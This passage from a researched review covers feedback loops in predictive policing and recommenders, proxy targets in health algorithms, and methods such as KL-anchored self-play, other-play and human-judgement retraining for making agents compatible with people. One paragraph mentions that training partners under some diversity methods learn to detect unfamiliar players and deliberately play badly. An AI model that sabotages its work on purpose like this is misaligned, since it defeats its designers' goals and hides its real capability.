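
Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California. To estimate where people really used drugs, they combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. The police records for 2010 looked very different. Two areas where most residents were non-white and had low incomes had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. (Lum later explained, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing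 and Bias*, that the data were a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description.)

For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded where the algorithm would have sent extra patrols. These patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

The algorithm passed on this disparity from the existing crime records, since its patrols had no effect on the records in this part of the study. Lum and Isaac tested feedback separately by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the added crimes in its later data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime occurred in the places it had targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the result indicates the direction of the effect but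 not its size in a real city.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop mathematically, using an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day, the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

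Suppose the two districts have equal crime, so that the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either. By chance, the records start with 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. The officer therefore goes to A with probability 0.6, and the next recorded crime also comes from A with probability 0.6. A's expected share of the records after that crime is

(6 + 0.6) / 11 = 0.6

which is what it was before. The same calculation applies at every later step. On average, the initial gap neither grows nor shrinks, even after thousands of patrols have found crime equally often in both districts.

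Individual runs vary because the first few discoveries have a large influence. A's share of patrols eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. A ends up with more than 70% of the patrols in about 27% of runs, and B gets more than half in about 25%. If the records had started with 60 and 40 crimes instead, B would get more than half in only about 2% of runs. A longer history of skewed records therefore makes the error harder to reverse.

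Ensign and colleagues prove that when crime rates differ, the urn model does eventually send nearly all patrols to one district. If visits to one district turn up crime 10% of the time and visits to the other 11%, the second district's share of patrols tends towards 100% in the very long run. But the shift is slow. Starting from ten records in each district and ignoring chance, the second district reaches a 60% share only after about 1,400 recorded crimes, which would take a single officer about 37 years. Reaching 90% would take about 350 billion recorded crimes.

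Patrols concentrate in one district faster when the differences between districts are larger or when old records are dropped. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, starting with 609 and 379 balls to represent their crime records. They estimated 3.69 drug-use incidents a day in the first district and 2.82 in the second, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. In proportion to estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation converged on sending it all of them.

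Calls from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. If crime is equal and the calls reflect this, even a small number of calls eventually brings each district's share of patrols to 50%. If crime is unequal, calls reduce the error but don't remove it. When calls and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the patrols, still above the correct 56.7%. Calls are also an imperfect guide to crime. Lum and Isaac point out that how much crime people report depends partly on how much they trust the police.

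### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered crimes before the software trains on them. The police keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example with 6 and 4 records, the expected number of new records per day is

district A: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

district B: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Because the two districts have the same amount of crime, they now add records at the same rate, and the initial gap fades. If A had twice as much crime as B, it would add twice as many records. The police could instead apply the same idea by keeping every record and giving less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

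The correction needs no change to the software. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm through a simulated year 300 times. Without the correction, its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right share. With it, they varied around the right share but remained noisy. Some noise is expected because the method discards data (52% of the discoveries in the example above). The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers make arrests in one district for things they ignore in another, the corrected records still contain that difference.

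Lum and Isaac used real police records, and Ensign and colleagues took their starting counts from the same data, but both studies simulated the patrols, so neither measured what happened in a city that used the software. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac's work did not involve actual PredPol predictions. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thus accepted the mechanism and disputed only whether it affects its customers. The loop should be weaker for a crime like car theft, which victims usually report.

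PredPol's founders later studied data from Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour whether the software or human analysts had predicted the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it is weak evidence against a feedback loop, because analysts who work from police records can create the same loop.

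### Narrower and broader viewing

Recommender systems offer much more data from real use. *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2022) followed 569,975 people who joined the Chinese video app Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. The app sorts its videos into hundreds of categories. The number of categories people watched rose for about two months and then fell over the rest of the year. A second measure, which is higher when people divide their viewing more evenly between categories, also fell, except among extremely active users.

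Feedback would produce this pattern, but so would newcomers who try everything and then settle on what they like. People watched a narrower range of videos than the app showed them, so their own choices contributed. How well the app chose videos that people would watch also had almost no correlation with how varied their viewing was (−0.05). Li and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish causes. *Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms* (2025) tried to separate the two influences for 118,386 new users of social media, and found that 55.7% lost diversity within a year and that their own selections played a larger part than the algorithms.

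An experiment at Netflix provides evidence of the opposite. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) compared two randomly chosen groups among 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during that time. To measure concentration, they squared each title's share of all viewing and added the results. For three films, shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 0.375, while more even shares of 40%, 30% and 30% give 0.34.

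With the improved recommender, concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for viewing. People also watched 1.2% more distinct titles. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to those in the middle, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, attribute this pattern to the amount of data a recommender needs. When it can't predict someone's taste well, it defaults to popular titles. A better recommender needs less data to find a good match, but there is still too little data on titles that hardly anyone has watched.

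The groups were assigned at random, so the improvements very probably caused the change. But both groups used a recommender that had developed over many years of Netflix viewing, so the experiment cannot show what people would watch without any feedback. An earlier paper, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), used a model of viewers' choices to estimate that if Netflix recommended whatever was popular, engagement would fall by 12% and viewing would become less diverse. Personalisation thus seems to broaden viewing compared with recommending what is popular, which is some evidence against the common assumption that learning from behaviour always narrows it.

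The Kuaishou and Netflix results also concern different kinds of variety. Suppose four people each watch only one film, a different one for each person, and a recommender then persuades them all to watch the same two films. Each person now watches two films instead of one, but the group as a whole watches two instead of four. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this combination when they used Amazon data to simulate recommenders that retrain repeatedly on purchases. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of items, but purchases overall became more concentrated on a few popular ones.

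An experiment that changed a recommender's own data gives more direct evidence that such data can leave something out. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) reserved places for new and little-watched videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it lost its reserved place and had to compete with the rest. The researchers divided both users and videos into groups, because in an ordinary trial, which divides only the users, a video that finds an audience in one group can spread to the other.

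Over three months, 48% more videos in the group with reserved places went on to receive 10,000 further positive responses than in the comparison group. The increase was similar for videos that received a million or ten million. The usual system had apparently missed many videos that people would have liked, because it had rarely shown them to anyone. Creators in the group with reserved places also responded by making more videos that found an audience, which accounted for part of the increase.

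### A fault in the target

A deployed system can also neglect people's needs for reasons unrelated to its own data. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted the cost of patients' care rather than how ill they were, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. According to the paper, removing the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

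Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees doctors easily and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A program that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second. More data from any source would not change this ranking. If the program learned to predict the number of illnesses instead, the patients would get equal scores. How much this helps in practice depends on how well the new label measures illness, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may also have fewer recorded diagnoses.

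Cost is an incomplete proxy objective, like those that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. The bank in the earlier example wants to know who will repay, and its label is repayment, so a new label would not help. It could learn more, however, by lending to a few refused applicants at random. The health program would gain nothing from that kind of exploration, because it would only collect more data on costs.

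The two faults can look the same from outside, since both leave some people with less than they should get. Telling them apart requires knowing how the records were produced. Lum and Isaac's twofold disparity was present before the algorithm had influenced any simulated patrols, so it is the same kind of fault as the health program's. Feedback caused only the later growth in the algorithm's confidence. A system can have both faults. For example, if extra help raised the recorded costs of the patients who received it, and the developers retrained the health program on those costs, the program would tend to choose the same patients again.

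Researchers can rarely separate these causes using ordinary logs. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes this problem on video sites, where people's preferences shape the recommendations and what they watch then shapes their preferences. Su and colleagues addressed it by deliberately changing which videos the system showed. Obermeyer and colleagues did not need to intervene, because they could compare the scores with separate evidence of how ill the patients were. A bank has no comparable evidence about the people it refused.

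## Trials of human data and other means of making behaviour compatible with people

An agent trained by self-play cannot learn people's conventions by trying actions it would normally avoid, because it plays only with copies of itself, and they have no more information about those conventions than it does. Someone has to supply that information, and researchers have tested how little is enough.

### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

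The best-tested method begins by training a network to imitate records of what people did. This network is the anchor policy, τ. The agent, π, then learns by self-play or searches for good moves as usual, but with a penalty for departing from the anchor. Training reduces the quantity

task loss + λ × KL(π‖τ)

The task loss falls as the agent earns more reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two policies are in a given situation:

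KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) ln [π(a) / τ(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that drivers who reach a narrow gap wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time. For an agent that waits half the time and goes half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. For an agent that goes 99% of the time, it is about 2.2.

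In a single decision, the best policy under this penalty chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a. Suppose going through the gap earns 0.1 more than waiting. With λ = 1, the agent goes 10.9% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. With λ = 0.1 it goes 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 more than 99.9%. If λ is too large, the agent therefore copies the anchor and gains little from its own experience, while if λ is too small, it behaves almost as it would have without human data.

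If both actions earn the same reward, the factor e^(Q(a)/λ) cancels and the best policy matches people exactly, however small λ is. Pure conventions start out this way, since neither side of the road is better until other drivers have chosen one. A weak penalty can settle such a choice, but it does much less to preserve a courtesy that lowers the agent's reward.

Even for conventions, a weak penalty can fail if the program has already settled on a different habit. In the example of the two approaching cars, which score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, suppose people keep right 99% of the time. If the program has no habit yet, the formula moves it straight to the right. But if 99% of its copies already keep left, keeping left scores 0.98 more on average than keeping right. With λ = 0.1 the program stays on the left, and only a stronger penalty, such as λ = 0.5, moves it to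 the right.

Some researchers swap π and τ in the divergence, as in the penalty for the Hanabi stand-ins. The version above, unlike the swapped one, grows without limit when the agent does something people never do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), who developed the method for games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did not find the exact form critical for their purposes.

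### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues added search to networks that imitate human players. In this search, which is the kind AlphaZero uses, the network suggests moves and one setting controls how closely the search follows them, much as λ does. On its own, an imitation network predicted 53.2% of the moves of chess players rated 1900 to 1999. Search with a moderate setting raised this to 54.3%. When the search gave too little weight to the network's suggestions, accuracy fell to 52.4%.

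Many settings also made the programs much stronger, and under some settings they won over 90% of games against the same network without search. Programs that only imitate strong players tend to be weaker than those players, probably because the players plan ahead. Planning can therefore make a program both stronger and more humanlike.

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, a search method that computes an approximate equilibrium in which every player is penalised for departing from human habits. With the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted human orders better than search without a penalty. These tests used recorded games and other programs, with no human opponents.

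Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into self-play training to produce an agent called Diplodocus. People differ in how closely they follow common practice, so the program draws a random λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each player. Diplodocus itself plays with the lowest value, except on the first turn. It therefore models the other players as behaving more or less like people, but chooses its own moves mostly to raise its score.

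The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and they received hourly pay to reduce their incentive to collude. Two other programs took part: DORA, which had learned without human data, and BRBot, which had trained to do well against players that simply imitate people. Each program played 50 games. With seven players, an average result is 14.3%.

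| Program | Average score | Standard error (points) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

("High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ used in training, and regular players are those who played at least five games.) The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be. The tournament is good evidence that human data helps an agent play with people, but weak evidence that an anchor is the best way to use that data. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus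 as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

A simpler way to use human data is to start self-play from a network that already imitates people. This had helped an earlier agent do much better than DORA against SearchBot. But when Bakhtin and colleagues retrained an agent this way, it still drifted away from human play as training went on. In a mixed pool of programs it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. A variant designed to limit the drift scored 20%.

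### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an anchor needs. They took 200 nine-second recordings of people driving Waymo's cars, 30 minutes in total, from the company's existing logs. A network trained to imitate these recordings completed only 37% of test drives without colliding or leaving the road. The team then trained a new agent by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The agent received a reward only for reaching its goal safely, and a penalty, with λ = 0.075, for departing from the imitator. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

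The main test used 10,000 new scenes in which the agent drove one car and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The last row of the table shows SMART, a leading imitation model that learned from Waymo's full training set.

| Training | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
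|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10-minute anchor | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3-hour anchor | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30-hour anchor | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation, 52 days of data | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With the 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the rate for imitation on 52 days of data. More data hardly changed this figure. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with the share in which the agent's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%.

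The anchor also changed how the agents drove. Without it, they reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for anchored agents. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that training favours the fastest route because delayed rewards count for less, whereas a human driver only wants to arrive in reasonable time. In videos of the test drives, the anchored agents kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

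Other results were worse or unchanged. The 10-minute anchor raised the total collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%, and every anchored agent left the road about twice as often as the agent without an anchor. Using 30 minutes of data left the share of successful drives almost unchanged.

Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total reveals another drawback. Collisions that were not the agent's fault under the rule rose from 0.6% of drives without an anchor to 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes, and returned to 0.6% only with 30 hours. The cause may be that replayed cars follow their recorded paths even when something is in the way. If the agent waits where the original driver moved on, a replayed car can hit it from behind, although a live driver would probably have braked.

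In the 200 scenes in which the most paths crossed, the agent without an anchor caused collisions in 4.9% of drives against replayed traffic, compared with 2.6% with the 30-minute anchor and 2.8% with the 3-hour anchor. The imitation model's rate was 2.7%, so the anchored agents no longer had a clear advantage over it. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran these scenes with simulated drivers that follow a simple rule to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which helps show how much the replays matter. Against this reactive traffic, the rate was 3.8% without an anchor, 2.8% with 30 minutes of data and 3.6% with 3 hours. Given the margins of error, the 3-hour anchor may have made no difference.

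The agents also received much human information that the 30-minute figure doesn't count. They practised in up to 50,000 scenes, with starting positions and goals taken from real traffic. Agents with the same 30-minute anchor that trained on only 10 scenes caused collisions in 14% of drives. Real starting points and destinations probably also discourage driving on the wrong side of the road, since most of them are on the correct side.

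No live driver took part. Cornelisse and colleagues say it remains an open question how far the results would carry over to real roads.

### Larger anchors and hand-written rewards

A better imitation model might be a better anchor for self-play. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a large traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings. At every step, the model uses the whole scene to assign a probability to each action for each road user. On a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the anchored agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The anchored agents ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models.

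The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. Agents anchored to a small traffic model that scored 0.64 on this benchmark scored 0.73 themselves. This fits the finding that a poor driver trained on 30 minutes of data can still be a useful anchor.

The form of the penalty mattered more. Chang and colleagues also rewarded agents for actions that were likely under the traffic model. Without the KL penalty, this reward did not improve overall realism, and the agents strayed further from the recorded paths than agents trained on the task alone. This may be because an agent rewarded for likely actions does best by always choosing the most likely one. If drivers at a junction turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, it would always turn left. Its KL divergence from the drivers' behaviour would then be ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, so the penalty would push it back towards the human mixture.

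This study tested agents only in simulation. In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements during training, which, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out, makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the anchor and how much from the recordings.

Gigaflow shows that designers can get cautious, natural-looking driving without an anchor. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random changes to the simulation, such as making some drivers blind to others. They argue that collecting an hour of driving data takes much less work, but they did not train a comparable agent with hand-written rewards, so their results do not show which approach produces better driving. People can read a written reward and change one term, whereas an anchor's preferences are spread across a whole network. However, somebody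 must think of each reward term in advance.

### A few observations to pick the convention

An agent that already drives well may need only a hint about which convention to follow. In observationally augmented self-play, Lerer and Peysakhovich give the agent a few examples of what members of an existing group did in particular situations. Training rewards the agent for doing well in self-play and for assigning a high probability to the observed actions. Unlike the KL penalty, the second reward applies only to the observed situations.

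The method assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. A handful of actions is compatible with countless policies but very few equilibria. For example, one car keeping right rules out the equilibrium in which everyone keeps left.

In the grid-world traffic game, adding a few observations of each agent to self-play led the new agent to the group's convention, and it scored nearly as well as agents that had trained with the group. Imitating the same observations without self-play did not work. In another game, where partners had to take risks to reach a joint goal, the method found conventions that ordinary self-play very rarely reached. The partners in all these tests were trained agents, not people.

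The extra term can also create false equilibria. Suppose five agents choose between A and B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally they all end up choosing A or all choosing B. If the data forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of the four gains by switching. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing the weight of the data over time to avoid this, though a constant weight worked in their experiments.

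### Training without examples of human behaviour

Other-play, introduced in 2020 by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues, uses no human data and teaches an agent to avoid arbitrary choices. Suppose two partners must meet without talking, either at one of nine identical cafés for 1 point or at a station for 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on a café, but two trained separately pick the same one only one time in nine. Other-play randomly relabels the cafés for one partner during training, so that choosing any café earns 1/9 of a point on average. The station still earns 0.9, so both agents learn to go there.

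Other-play finds a choice that makes sense for strangers with no shared history, so it can miss a local convention. If everyone in town always meets at the third café, the agent will still wait at the station. Someone also has to tell the training program which options are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with people in Hanabi and reported preliminary evidence that these agents scored higher than self-play agents. Off-belief learning, a later method whose agents miss the finesse, also tries to avoid arbitrary conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data had some success in simplified settings but had not proved competitive with people in large cooperative games.

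Another approach, which includes fictitious co-play, prepares the agent for many conventions by varying its training partners. Some of these methods increase variety more directly by training each new partner to do well with its own copy and badly with the existing partners. The new partner may then learn to detect when it is not playing with its copy and deliberately play badly. Mixed-play makes this sabotage less rewarding by starting some games with moves from a mixture of partners, then requiring the new partner to continue well with its copy. An unfamiliar situation is then no longer a reliable sign that the other player is not its copy.

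Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the training environments as well as the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a set of partners by self-play in randomly generated Overcooked kitchens, then trained a final agent with these partners in many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves.

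A simpler task showed why training needed to vary both the partners and the surroundings. Two agents had to choose between two goals and both reach the same one. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions but less well with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and positions. Varying the positions had evidently not stopped the self-play agents from developing private conventions.

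Zhang and colleagues tested the agents with 73 people recruited online. Each person played short games with six types of agent, in random order, in two of the original Overcooked kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including those trained by fictitious co-play and mixed-play. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five had trained specifically for them.

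This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to work with unfamiliar people without examples of human play, at least when both are playing for the same score. But its training partners had learned only from the game's official reward, so an agent trained this way could still spoil its partner's tomato soup.

### Writing the norms down

If researchers can work out what makes human interactions go well, they can tell the agent directly. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 short games between people. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and each wants to cross a junction first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the driver loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

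Yang and colleagues compared games with high and low joint scores and derived three principles: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and the player with the better starting position or speed should usually go first. They measured predictability by the entropy of the likely outcomes. The entropy is 1.58 bits if the car going first, the pedestrian going first and a collision are equally likely, and falls to 0.57 bits if one outcome has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.

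The team added the principles to the instructions of five language models. These models respond too slowly for a live game, so the team trained small, fast networks to copy one model's decisions and had the networks play with people. The joint score was nearly four times as high with the principles as with a plain description of the task, and 43% higher than when two people played together. However, it was only 12% higher than with an instruction just to prioritise avoiding collisions, so caution alone might account for much of the improvement.

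Small networks that imitated the recorded games did worse than the network with the principles when the programs played one another. The network trained on only the best human games also did worse than those trained on more varied games, probably because the best games didn't show how people recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks cannot learn the norms behind human coordination by imitation. Their comparison supports this for pure imitation but offers little evidence about anchors. In the driving study, self-play with an anchor was far more successful than the imitator used as the anchor.

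These agents were not self-taught either, because language models learn from human text. In a further, more relevant test, the team added the three principles to the reward of a reinforcement-learning agent. They report that the principles helped too, while agents with only the task reward did poorly.

### What an anchor copies

An anchor passes on people's mistakes along with their conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues limited this by using only the recordings of Waymo's own expert drivers, partly because they could not vouch for the other drivers on the road. Diplodocus avoids many human errors by playing with a very small λ. But the penalty does not depend on why people act as they do. In the narrow-gap example, people wait 90% of the time although going would earn 0.1 more. They might be waiting to spare the other driver a fright or because they misjudge the width of their car. A λ small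 enough to remove the error would therefore also remove the courtesy.

The usual tests have the same weakness, because they treat resemblance to the recordings as success. Chang and colleagues found that their realism benchmark penalised an agent for safely driving straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, the benchmark scored agents higher for repeating the collision.

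Even an agent that perfectly matched accurate recordings would only reproduce what people do, which often differs from what they want. Many drivers pass cyclists more closely than the cyclists would like. An agent trained to match those drivers would learn to do the same, and cyclists replayed from recordings would not react to show their discomfort.

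## Trials of correcting the representation or the reward itself

An agent can match every recording of human drivers without responding to what the drivers responded to. Suppose the recorded drivers slow down for children outside schools, where the road has zigzag markings. An agent with no internal variable for children can copy the drivers by reacting to the markings. A penalty for diverging from the drivers is then zero throughout the recordings, so it can't correct the agent. On a street with children but no markings, the agent drives past at its usual speed.

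More recordings would help only if they included enough streets of that kind, so researchers have also tried to change what a system represents and what it is rewarded for. All these methods depend on a person noticing something first, but what they have to notice varies considerably.

### Retraining image networks on human judgements

In the odd-one-out task, people look at three pictures and pick the one that fits least well with the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains that this choice implies the person sees the other two pictures as closer to each other than either is to the odd one. Most people who see a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish, so they group the fox with the cat. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) write that most vision networks, which rely more on visual features, pick the cat.

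Researchers can calculate a network's choice from its activations. If xᵢ is the list of activations for picture i, the similarity of two pictures is Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ, and the probability that the network treats i and j as the closest pair is

e^(Sᵢⱼ) / (sum of e^S over all three pairs)

Suppose the similarity is 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat. The network then pairs the fox with the starfish 67% of the time, which makes the cat the odd one out. It pairs the fox with the cat 24% of the time.

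*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes AligNet, a project that used human choices to retrain such networks. The data contain 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people but cover pictures of only 1,854 objects. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful networks trained directly on so few pictures immediately overfit and forget many of their earlier skills. The team therefore first trained a model to stand in for the human judges.

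They started with a network that had already learned from pictures and text, kept it fixed, and added a simple transformation of its activations:

x′ = Wx + b

Training adjusted W and b until the network's probabilities matched an estimate of how people's choices would divide for each set of three pictures. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling, so that pictures that had been near neighbours stayed near neighbours. The resulting teacher agreed with 61.7% of human choices on test data, where the estimated limit, given how often people disagree, was 66.7%.

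Next, the team sorted about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's activations. They drew ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. They then trained several other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. Training minimized a KL divergence like the one in the driving experiments, plus a penalty for moving far from the student's original weights.

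The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people to test the students. The table shows how often networks agreed with the majority choice; guessing would give 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Type of comparison | Before retraining | After retraining | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
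| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

On broad categories, the retrained networks agreed with the majority more often than a typical person did. This is possible because an individual has quirks, while the teacher had learned from thousands of people. The networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards.

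The retraining helped with ordinary tasks too. When networks had to learn new categories from one example each, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because they tend to fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Adding a human-centred component can therefore make a system better at its original task, at least when that task is recognising things that people named.

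Unlike AlphaZero, these networks did not generate their own training data. Before retraining, DINOv2, which had learned from unlabeled photographs, showed the best agreement on broad categories, and a classifier trained on human categories showed the worst. This still offers some support for the view that systems can reach human-like concepts without much human guidance. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the gap.

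The teacher's correction, which multiplies activations by W, can strengthen a faint distinction or weaken a dominant one, but it can't restore information that the network has discarded. Retraining a whole student network goes further, because the student can learn to extract something new from the pixels. However, the student still depends on a teacher that had only the simple correction to guide what it extracts.

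The method's main advantage is that nobody has to name the missing distinction. The participants only had to notice which picture looked out of place, and the network learned the distinction from their choices. But someone has to choose pictures that differ in the relevant way. A network trained on photographs of single objects can learn that a fox resembles a cat, but not that a narrow gap between two moving cars frightens the people inside them. A system may also learn people's concepts without adopting their values.

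Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their networks ignore context, although a person might group a knife with an apple in a kitchen and with a gun in a courtroom. They add that people and cultures group things differently, and that human judgements contain mistakes an engineer may not want to copy.

### Teaching a robot the feature it lacks

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses people's corrections to detect when something is missing from a robot's reward. In its main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person who fears a spill pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation, such as the height of the cup or how upright it is. If the features don't include distance from the laptop, no choice of weights can explain the push.

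To detect this, the robot assumes that people choose a path with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the path's reward and β measures how well the known features account for what people do. Suppose the direct path and a detour around the laptop have the same height and tilt, and the detour's extra length costs 1. The probability that a person prefers the detour is then

e^(−β) / (1 + e^(−β))

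This is 50% if β is 0, 27% if β is 1 and 0.7% if β is 5. A push towards the detour is therefore evidence that β is low. If the person had pressed the cup down towards the table instead, giving more weight to height could have explained the push, and β could have stayed high. When the estimate of β falls below a set threshold, the robot stops adjusting its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

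The person does this with feature traces. They place the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and guide it away until the distance seems safe. The robot treats the feature's value as falling from about 1 to about 0 along the way, allowing for some human error. Each point on a trace should therefore have a higher value than every later point, so a few movements provide a lot of information. A trace with 39 points gives 741 such comparisons, and ten traces give 7,410. Another 90 comparisons mark the ten starting points as similar in value to each other, and likewise the ten end points. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons.

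The robot then returns to the original push. It adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and updates the weight by

new weight = old weight − α × (total along the corrected path − total along the original path)

where α sets the size of the step and a positive weight makes the feature a cost. Suppose the laptop feature adds up to 4 along the direct path and 1 along the corrected one, and α is 0.5. The new weight is 0 − 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 1.5. Passing over the laptop now costs 6, while the detour costs 1.5 for the laptop and 1 for the extra length, so the robot takes the detour.

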